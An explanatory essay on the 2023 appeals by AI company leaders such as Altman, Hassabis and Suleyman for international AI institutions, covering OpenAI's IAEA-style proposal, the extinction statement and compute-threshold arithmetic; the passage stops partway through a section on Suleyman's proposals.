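# AI company leaders' 2023 calls for international AI institutions

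## Which companies and events lay behind the appeals of 2023?

In 2023 the heads of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) asked governments to regulate it. Some of them wanted an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was founded in 1957 and promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects it for diversion to weapons. Several signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and some told the United States Senate that the law should require licences or tests for powerful models. By mid-2024 talk of American leadership had replaced most of these appeals. In 2026 the same people made similar appeals.

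The lab leaders were chiefly Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI. Much of what they said concerned systems that did not yet exist, so their terms need defining. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, which in the spring of 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term, and OpenAI itself has defined it in different ways. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company's early 2023 statement of its plans, describes it more vaguely as systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, the May 2023 post that proposed "something like an IAEA", uses "superintelligence" for future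 systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

The choice of word has practical consequences. A rule for frontier models would have bound OpenAI and Google straight away, while a rule for superintelligence might have bound nobody for years. (OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.)

### The companies

OpenAI began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Elon Musk, a cofounder and its largest early donor, broke with it and left the board in 2018. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, described the company's unusual structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a profit-making subsidiary and legal limits capped what investors and staff could earn from it. OpenAI also promised in its charter that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with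 that project and start helping it.

OpenAI's money came largely from Microsoft, under its chief executive Satya Nadella. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, and agreed to another $10 billion in January 2023, according to *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023). OpenAI (2023) announced the January deal only as a "multi-billion dollar investment" over several years. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, as Altman stressed to the Senate, but it supplied the supercomputers and built OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine.

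Google, the established power in AI, had bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg had founded the London laboratory in 2010, and it was famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A separate Google research division had developed the transformer, the design used in ChatGPT and most later language models. Google had therefore done much of the science behind ChatGPT, but a smaller company, OpenAI, turned it into a widely known product.

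Anthropic was founded in 2021, mostly by people from OpenAI. Mollman writes that the founders had grown disillusioned with changes in OpenAI's strategy and culture. One former OpenAI employee said that safety talk there often seemed "just a fig leaf for business concerns". Anthropic described itself as a safety and research company, and it was also building Claude, a direct competitor to ChatGPT. In February 2023 it announced a partnership with Google, which reportedly paid $300 million for about a tenth of the company.

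Inflection AI was the newest and smallest of the group. After leaving Google, Suleyman started the company in 2022 with LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman and the researcher Karén Simonyan. It released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023. Other firms, notably Meta in the United States and Baidu in China, were also building large language models, but their leaders took little part in the appeals.

These companies had close ties to one another. Google owned one leading lab and part of a second, Microsoft funded a third, and two of the four lab leaders had left one of the other labs to start their own. Their later calls for coordination therefore involved former colleagues as well as competitors.

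### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

OpenAI quietly released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* quotes Altman calling it an "early demo of what's possible". In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The November release mainly widened access, since anyone with a free account could now hold a conversation with a language model.

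*ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by UBS analysts that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch. TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach that number, and Instagram took two and a half years. The ChatGPT figure is an outside estimate from web-traffic data, but even a much lower one would have shown investors and Google that a great many people were using ChatGPT.

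Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", fearing for the company's hold on internet search. On 6 February, the company announced a test of its own chatbot, Bard (Fortune, 2023). Nadella openly enjoyed Google's reaction, saying in an interview, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*).

The larger response came on 20 April, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge of the new Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that they needed to work faster and that they would build more general AI "safely and responsibly". DeepMind had a reputation inside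 the company for research with no immediate use in products. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, interpreted the merger as tying DeepMind more closely to the rest of the business. They also reported complaints from Google workers that the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

After ChatGPT had widened access to AI, OpenAI released a much more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, reported that the model passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI had spent six months testing and adjusting the model before release, and had asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Altman later told the Senate that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had also run a preliminary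 test of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

However, OpenAI published few technical details, and some observers criticised it for withholding even the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Fortune (2023) also noted, in the week of the launch, that Microsoft had just laid off one of its responsible AI teams. Outsiders therefore had to take much of the safety work on trust while the firms were visibly hurrying.

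Politicians took notice over the same months. The public first worried about students using ChatGPT to cheat on homework. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that by May these concerns had widened to falsehoods, copyright and lost jobs. European lawmakers were already drafting broad rules for AI, while Congress gave no immediate sign of doing so. Altman became the technology's public face. He dined with dozens of members of Congress the night before his first Senate testimony and planned a tour of capitals and major cities across six continents.

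### The pause letter

The first prominent demand for outside control in 2023 was partly aimed at the lab leaders and came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. It published an open letter dated 22 March, whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to it quickly.

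The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes a passage from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. In it, the company had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and that the most advanced developers might agree to limit the growth of compute, the computing power used to create new models. The letter adds, "We agree. That point is now."

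Besides an immediate halt, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" lists measures for governments to put in place: new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm. Several of these measures appeared in the lab leaders' own proposals within two months, but the immediate halt did not.

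Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by 29 March. The total eventually passed 31,000. Besides Musk and Wozniak, the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind modern AI, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Suleyman did not sign. A spokesperson for Anthropic called it helpful that people were debating different approaches to safety, but did not commit the company to anything.

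Critics attacked the letter for several reasons. Kahn points out that it does not explain how to measure a model's power or verify a pause. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the company Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and argued that only governments could enforce it, and that it would be anti-competitive for them to do so. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter added to the hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already happening. Narayanan also suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate, a suspicion that the lab leaders' own appeals would also raise throughout the year.

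Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reports that Hoffman attributed Musk's signature to jealousy and said that Musk and others wanted time to catch up. The outlet had found that Musk was buying thousands of graphics processors for an AI project, which gives the charge some support. Hoffman was hardly neutral, though, because he had cofounded Inflection.

Altman said little about the letter until 13 April, when he answered a question about it at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event. He said he really agreed with parts of its thrust, and cited the months OpenAI had spent studying GPT-4 before release. But SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, calling that part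 of the letter "sort of silly".

This answer is slightly strange, because if OpenAI had no plans to train a successor for some time, a public promise to wait six months might have constrained it little and would have put pressure on Google to match it. Altman made no such promise. Perhaps "some time" meant less than six months, or perhaps he objected to binding the company at all; his remarks at the event don't make this clear. He did say that OpenAI was adding features to GPT-4 that raised their own safety issues, and that safety standards had to rise as capabilities did. By the end of May he had signed the much shorter statement on extinction, which did not ask anyone to stop. Many other leading figures who had not signed the March letter also signed it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

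### Hinton's departure and the White House meeting

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had done some of the basic research on neural networks, and journalists often called him the "godfather of AI". He wrote on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), his worries included convincing fake images and text, job losses, and machines becoming smarter than people. He had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He believed scientists should not expand AI further until they understood whether they could control it.

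Hinton's resignation was harder to dismiss as self-interested than the pause letter. Opponents could accuse Musk, who had signed the letter, of wanting to catch up, but Hinton was giving up a post at a leading AI company and had no rival product to sell.

Three days later, on 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met four chief executives at the White House: Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai. The official list of participants does not include Hassabis or Suleyman. President Joe Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023).

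The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists three main subjects of discussion: openness about AI systems, ways to test their safety, and security against attack. It does not mention licences or an international agency. The executives agreed that more safeguards were needed, and their only recorded commitment was to keep talking to the administration. Within three weeks, Altman went much further in public, before the Senate and then on OpenAI's website.

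### The main appeals, May to November 2023

The list includes two official occasions, in July and November, at which governments sought something from the companies in return.

- 16 May: Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that the most powerful models should need a government licence.
- 22 May: Altman and his OpenAI cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever propose "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence.
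- 23 May: Fortune (2023) reports Pichai's call for more international cooperation on AI rules.
- 25 May: Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publishes a plan that includes licences for highly capable models.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes the extinction statement, with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories.
- 12 June: Altman, in Tokyo, is "quite optimistic" about global coordination, according to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023).
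- 21 July: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Inflection, make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- 25 July: Amodei asks the Senate for mandatory testing of powerful models.
- October: Suleyman and Hassabis separately call for an international expert panel on AI, modelled on the United Nations' climate panel.
- 1–2 November: Lab leaders join ministers at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.

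## What did OpenAI mean by "something like an IAEA"?

Six days after Altman told the Senate that the most powerful models should need a licence, OpenAI published a much broader request, *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman wrote with Brockman and Sutskever. At about 800 words, it is closer to a sketch than a policy paper, and the three founders called it their "initial thinking". But its details matter because Altman promoted its central idea around the world over the following weeks.

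### Coordination, inspection and research

The founders first called for coordination among the leading projects, so that superintelligence would arrive safely and in a way that society could absorb. They suggested two ways to do this, without saying which they preferred. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI capability grows each year. A joint project would end much of the competition between the labs, and perhaps OpenAI's existence as an independent company, while a growth limit would slow every company down but leave them all in business.

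The comparison with the IAEA belongs to their next proposal, an international authority over every project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. OpenAI gave this authority the powers

- to inspect AI systems,
- to require audits,
- to test whether systems comply with safety standards,
- to restrict how widely developers deploy them, and
- to set conditions on how securely developers guard them.

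The founders' list of powers ends with "etc.", so it may be incomplete, but it does not explicitly include the power to forbid a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or to stop one halfway. This seems a strange gap, because the founders wanted the new organisation to back the yearly growth limit, and it is hard to see how inspectors could hold a company to that limit without the power to stop its training runs.

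The founders also called for research into how to make a superintelligence safe, which they described as an open question. The authority would depend on the answer, because inspectors can check a system against a safety standard only if somebody knows what the standard should contain.

OpenAI imagined creating the authority in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what an agency "might one day require". Individual countries would then implement the same requirements, and the international body would presumably come last. This order has a practical appeal because a company can start testing its models immediately, while a treaty takes years.

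Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) examined national regulation in much more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper's many contributors included Miles Brundage and Jade Leung of OpenAI, whom the founders had thanked for help with their post, although not every contributor endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough and thought governments would have to intervene. They also worried that companies would move to countries with looser rules, so they suggested regulating the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. Companies would then have a reason to comply, because they want to keep their customers. This might work for products on sale, but it would do less about a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use.

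### What the founders left outside the agency's reach

The founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. They thought the systems of 2023 were about as risky as other internet technologies. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023) quotes Brockman as saying at a conference that week that OpenAI was not thinking of current open-source models, or "even necessarily the GPT4s of today". He had in mind models several big steps further on and wanted the policy in place before anyone built them, so an IAEA-like agency that opened in 2023 would have had nothing to inspect for some time.

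The founders also wrote that the agency should deal with existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. This probably makes agreement easier, since governments that would never accept a common rule on political speech might still accept one on catastrophic accidents.

Finally, they rejected a halt to development. They expected enormous benefits from superintelligence and thought stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". Because it cost less to build every year and the number of developers was growing quickly, a ban would need something like global surveillance and might still fail.

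That argument causes trouble for their own proposal, because an authority that must inspect every project above a threshold has to find them all, including those whose owners want to hide them. If falling costs and a growing number of developers make a ban unenforceable, they also make inspection harder each year. OpenAI's partial answer was that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", since very large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their scheme relied on the same assumption, and that it might need major changes if millions of actors could afford to build such models. The founders could reply that inspecting a handful of giant projects is less intrusive than preventing everyone from building one, which is true as long as only giant projects can reach the threshold.

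### "Likely", "eventually" and the missing details

OpenAI wrote that "we are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", which hedges on whether the world will need the agency ("likely"), when it will need it ("eventually") and what form it should take ("something like"). OpenAI did not propose a deadline or ask any government to open negotiations. The same sentence is much firmer about the agency's powers, stating that any project above the threshold "will need to be subject to" the authority.

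They also left out most of what diplomats would have to negotiate. They did not say which countries would belong to the authority, how members would vote, or what the penalty would be for a company that trains a model in secret or a government that turns inspectors away. The post does not mention China, although American developers would have a strong reason to refuse an agreement that left out Chinese ones. The founders did not give a value for the threshold either. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* pointed out that they had not defined superintelligence beyond calling it far more capable than AGI.

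The founders acknowledged one of these gaps. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

Some vagueness is reasonable in a first proposal, especially an 800-word post, which has no room to set out a world body's voting rules. But Altman was still recommending an IAEA-like body in general terms in February 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*.

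### A compute threshold, worked through

The threshold is the easiest of the missing details to fill in. OpenAI allowed it to be a measure of capability or of resources. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a capability threshold depends on what a model can do, while a compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training it. An inspector who wants to act before a model exists has a good reason to use compute, because a developer knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no rigorous method could predict whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities.

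Two quantities determine most of that computation: the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the usual approximation for the total, C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The six comes from two passes through the model for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues left out some smaller amounts of computation, such as those for the table that turns tokens into numbers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language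 Models* (2026) still describes the formula as widely used.

Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵, operations. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives the two best-known legal thresholds as 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in the 2023 US executive order on AI. The model's training computation is six times the European threshold and 60% of the American one. With the same number of parameters, the company could use almost 17 trillion tokens before it reached 10²⁶ operations.

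(The formula agrees well with an official example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the European Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² operations. Multiplying the two numbers by six gives the same figure.)

Anderljung and colleagues had offered 10²⁶ as an example threshold in July 2023, three months before the executive order. They liked compute thresholds because they are simple and objective, and because a company that can pay for that much computation can usually also pay to comply with the rules. They saw two main drawbacks. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models, so a model below the threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous. A developer could also publish a model just below the threshold, which someone else could then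 train further until it crossed it.

The first of these drawbacks leads to disagreement about whether a threshold should rise or fall. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that it might fall over time to make up for better algorithms, which would keep it tied to a fixed level of danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny, meant to rise so that it covers only a few frontier systems, which would keep the regulator's workload small. OpenAI's founders wanted both results, because they were concerned with systems of unprecedented power and also wanted ordinary developers left alone. They could have both only while the dangerous systems remained the few most expensive ones.

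By mid-2026, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the American threshold of 10²⁶.

### What a yearly growth limit would have meant

The proposed limit on capability growth has received less attention than the agency, but it is arguably more radical, since it would slow the leading companies even if they passed every inspection. OpenAI had suggested something similar in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in the remark about limiting compute that the pause letter quoted, but the founders' May post proposed limiting capability instead. OpenAI had also written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that slowing down at critical moments would probably be important, partly to give society time to adapt.

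Compute is much easier to measure, so it makes a better worked example. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, training compute would grow from the European threshold to the American one in about 17 months.

Suppose governments had agreed that frontier training compute could at most double each year. Both paths in the table start from the size of the Grok 4 training run.

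| Years from start | Growth of 5× a year | Limit of 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

OpenAI never proposed a specific limit, but even a fairly generous one, such as a hypothetical rule letting the largest training run double in size each year, would have been a drastic change. If runs would otherwise grow fivefold a year, the largest run allowed after three years would be about a sixteenth of the size of the unrestricted one. The companies would need seven years to reach the size they would otherwise have reached in three. Epoch AI estimates that the true growth rate is between fourfold and sixfold a year, which would make the wait between six and nearly eight years.

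A limit on capability itself would be harder to write. Epoch AI also keeps an index that combines models' scores on many tests. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. A cap of 7 points a year would halve the current pace of the best score. But a regulator would have to trust the index, and a developer learns a model's score only after training it, when the model may already have exceeded the cap. Anderljung and colleagues suggested experimenting on small versions of a model to predict how the full version will behave, and listed avoiding large jumps between generations among possible safety standards. They called such practices "nascent".

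The index figures also suggest that a compute cap would not be a safe substitute. Progress on the index became more than twice as fast with the reasoning models, while Epoch AI reports a single fivefold trend in training compute since 2020. A regulator watching only training compute could have missed the acceleration.

OpenAI's proposal to limit growth "at the frontier" also left unclear who would gain. It might have meant that companies further behind could grow as fast as they liked until they caught up, in which case OpenAI, then the leader, would give up its advantage. If each company had its own limit instead, the 2023 ranking would stay the same, with OpenAI at the top. The founders did not say which version they meant.

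### Altman's world tour

Altman and a team from OpenAI travelled to 25 cities in 22 countries over four weeks in May and June 2023, according to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). In Seoul on 9 June he accepted that he was on a "diplomatic mission", as Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023) reports.

In Paris on 26 May, shortly after Altman had clashed with European regulators over their planned AI law, an audience member asked him whether global regulation was really possible. *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman* (adnanelhb, 2023), a machine transcript by an attendee, records a fuller defence of the idea than the post contains. Altman said that nobody could stop smaller and weaker models from spreading, and that this was fine. He hoped that a global framework for the frontier could still prevent the worst harms, because studying the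 most powerful models first would give society time to prepare for the "giant pack" behind them. On this account, the agency works partly as an early warning system, which doesn't require it to control every dangerous model forever as long as the frontier stays well ahead of everyone else.

Altman made the nuclear comparison most directly in Abu Dhabi on 6 June. Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), an Associated Press report, quotes him saying, "We face existential risk." He cited the IAEA as a case where the world had recognised a very dangerous technology and agreed on guard rails. He also called his message "nuanced", because AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". The post similarly proposed light treatment of current systems and strong powers over future ones.

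Altman told his hosts in the United Arab Emirates that he hoped "this place can play a real role". However, according to the report, the country is an autocracy that tightly controls speech, and rights groups say it regularly uses spyware against activists and journalists. An earlier speaker, the head of an AI company belonging to the Emirati group G42, called the country "a political powerhouse" that would be central to regulating AI globally. An agency that tracks the world's computing power would hold sensitive information, and the founders had not said which governments should have access to it.

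The next day, in New Delhi, Altman said he wanted India to lead the conversation on global AI rules when it hosted the G20 summit later that year, according to Patel (2023) in *India should take lead on global AI regulations, OpenAI's Altman says*. Patel also reports that someone asked him whether he was seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that the regulated firms shape to suit themselves, for example by burdening smaller rivals. He answered that smaller companies should stay unregulated so they could flourish. The Star's *OpenAI against regulation of smaller AI startups* (2023) quotes his firmest statement of this position: "The only regulation we have called for is on ourselves and people bigger." This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI wanted to burden start-ups, but it does not address a start-up that grows until it reaches the threshold and then faces rules the established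 companies helped write.

Inc42's *AI An Existential Risk, Need Global Laws To Regulate The Space* reports that Altman said in New Delhi that if governments did nothing, OpenAI would develop norms with any interested companies around the world. The post had described voluntary action by companies as the first stage on the way to an international authority, and Altman was now also presenting it as a fallback if the later stages never happened.

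On 10 June, Altman spoke by video to a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation backed by China's science ministry and the city government. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) quotes him as saying that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", and reports him saying that making advanced AI safe required the best minds from around the world, including China's. (OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China.) He wanted all countries to have the same guardrails for AGI and to set them through an inclusive process, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023). By calling for China to help write the rules, he filled part of the gap left by OpenAI's post.

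It is less clear that Altman asked his Chinese audience for inspectors. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) summarises two requests, for international norms and for cooperation that would build trust in a "verifiable" way. As a starting point, he suggested that researchers share more of their technical advances in safety while respecting intellectual property, which is far less than an authority that audits laboratories. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), from the state-run Global Times, does report that he referred to the IAEA, but in a sentence almost identical to one in the Associated Press report from Abu Dhabi, so he may not have repeated the comparison in Beijing.

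Altman argued there that great powers had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times. But the Global Times also quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who expected geopolitical tensions to make an international rule hard to form, although he thought cooperation might be possible in some areas. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips eight months earlier. An IAEA-like agency would have to count those chips, and each government now had a reason to hide its supply from the other.

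OpenAI's account of the tour, published on 29 June, was more modest than Altman's optimistic remarks in Tokyo. The company wrote that the policymakers he met supported "exploring a global framework" for powerful future systems, and that they wanted continuing dialogue with the leading labs and safety commitments from them. Its plans for the following months included safety tests before release, work on tracing AI-generated content and better performance in languages other than English, but no further step towards an international agency.

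## What did the other lab leaders propose, and what did they sign together?

Altman and his main competitors, including Hassabis, Amodei and Suleyman, signed a one-sentence warning about human extinction that was published on 30 May 2023, partway through Altman's world tour. The four agreed about the danger, but over the next five months they and their companies made quite different proposals, ranging from a board that could order dangerous models off the internet to a panel that would only write reports.

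### The extinction statement

The statement is only 22 words long. Its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with other dangers to whole societies, among them nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, organised the statement. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the statement went first to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and then to several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day it was published.

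Many people besides the four lab leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Signatories from AI companies included OpenAI's Sutskever and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati; Legg of Google DeepMind; Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei; and two senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz. Signatories from outside the companies included Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and several professors in China, among them Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Chinese signatures are notable because OpenAI had left China out of its own proposal eight days earlier.

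The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as signatories in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but noted that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, was the most prominent researcher not to sign. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio.

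The organisers mainly wanted to change what people felt able to say in public. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private, and that many people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on an internet forum, the organisers said they hoped to bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without looking foolish. The statement could help do this without proposing anything, because a legislator who privately worried about extinction could now point to the heads of three leading AI companies.

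### What the signatories did not ask for

The statement contains no policy and names no institution. The phrase "should be a global priority" does not specify who should act or what they should do. The statement includes no estimate of how likely extinction is or when it might happen. Lab leaders could sign it and start training larger models without breaking any promise.

Hendrycks had left the policies out on purpose. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message, and that a short text could unite people who disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them. Experience supported him, since few people at the leading labs had signed the March pause letter, which made specific demands, but their chief executives signed the May statement. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of which rules they would have accepted. The signatures don't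 show that the executives were insincere either, since Hinton and many academics with no AI product to sell signed the same statement.

In the press release, Hendrycks went slightly further than the statement. He said that reducing the risk would "require global action", pointed to past cooperation on nuclear war, and wanted governments to "set up institutions" before AI caught them off guard, but he did not describe those institutions.

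Critics objected that talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing. The AI Now Institute's *The AI apocalypse*, a page for a broadcast discussion with the institute's director, Sarah Myers West, frames the question this way. Roose reports that sceptics thought the technology too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), LeCun made the same complaint in October and gave the exploitation of workers as an example of a real harm neglected in the debate.

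Hendrycks replied that governments and companies had to address both present harms and future dangers. He listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks, and said that the industry also had to confront the possibility of worse ones. He noted that pandemics had not been "on the public's radar" before COVID-19. His argument seems right insofar as a future danger doesn't make a present one less real. But the critics were worried about legislators' attention, which is limited, and a sentence that mentions only extinction doesn't draw any of it to biased mortgage decisions. Neither side established whether the warning displaced work on present harms. Some signatories' companies did work on both. For example, Microsoft's blueprint, published five days earlier, covers discrimination by banks as well as the control of very powerful models.

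### Hassabis and the three international bodies

In an interview with the Guardian in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, Hassabis called for immediate global action against dangers that included help with making bioweapons (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He described three international bodies in the order he would build them. OODA Loop's *AI risk must be treated as seriously as climate crisis* quotes him: "I think we have to start with something like the IPCC". He would "eventually" like to see a "Cern for AI safety", and then "maybe there's some kind of equivalent one day of the IAEA".

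These organisations do very different jobs.

- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988, reviews published research and tells governments what scientists know about climate change, its likely effects and the options for dealing with it. It does no original research and cannot order any country to cut emissions.
- CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, does research. Its member countries share the cost of machines, such as giant particle accelerators, that few of them could afford alone. An equivalent for AI safety would run experiments on how to make AI systems reliable.
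- The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and Hassabis described its AI counterpart as a body that "actually audits these things".

Of the bodies Hassabis proposed, only the last would check up on Google DeepMind, and he hedged that proposal the most. He used "have to" for the weakest body, "I'd like to see eventually" for a stronger one, and "maybe" and "one day" for the strongest.

This order makes some sense, because the research would give the auditors their standards. But it sits awkwardly with the urgency. Hassabis said of the slow response to climate change, "We can't afford the same delay with AI." Yet 27 years passed between the founding of the IPCC and the Paris Agreement, in which governments still choose their own targets. A panel alone would not have made AI rules arrive faster than climate rules did. (In July 2026 he asked for considerably more, a global watchdog led by the United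 States, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports.)

### Suleyman's two proposals

Suleyman made the most ambitious proposal of any lab leader that year in *The AI power paradox*, an August 2023 essay with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. They argued that nuclear arms control was a poor model for AI because private companies controlled the technology, and AI systems were far easier to develop, steal and copy than nuclear weapons. Meta's first Llama model had leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March. Restricting chips might slow training, but it does little to stop copies from spreading, because a finished model needs far fewer chips to run. In October, Suleyman helped write one of the most modest proposals from a lab leader that year.

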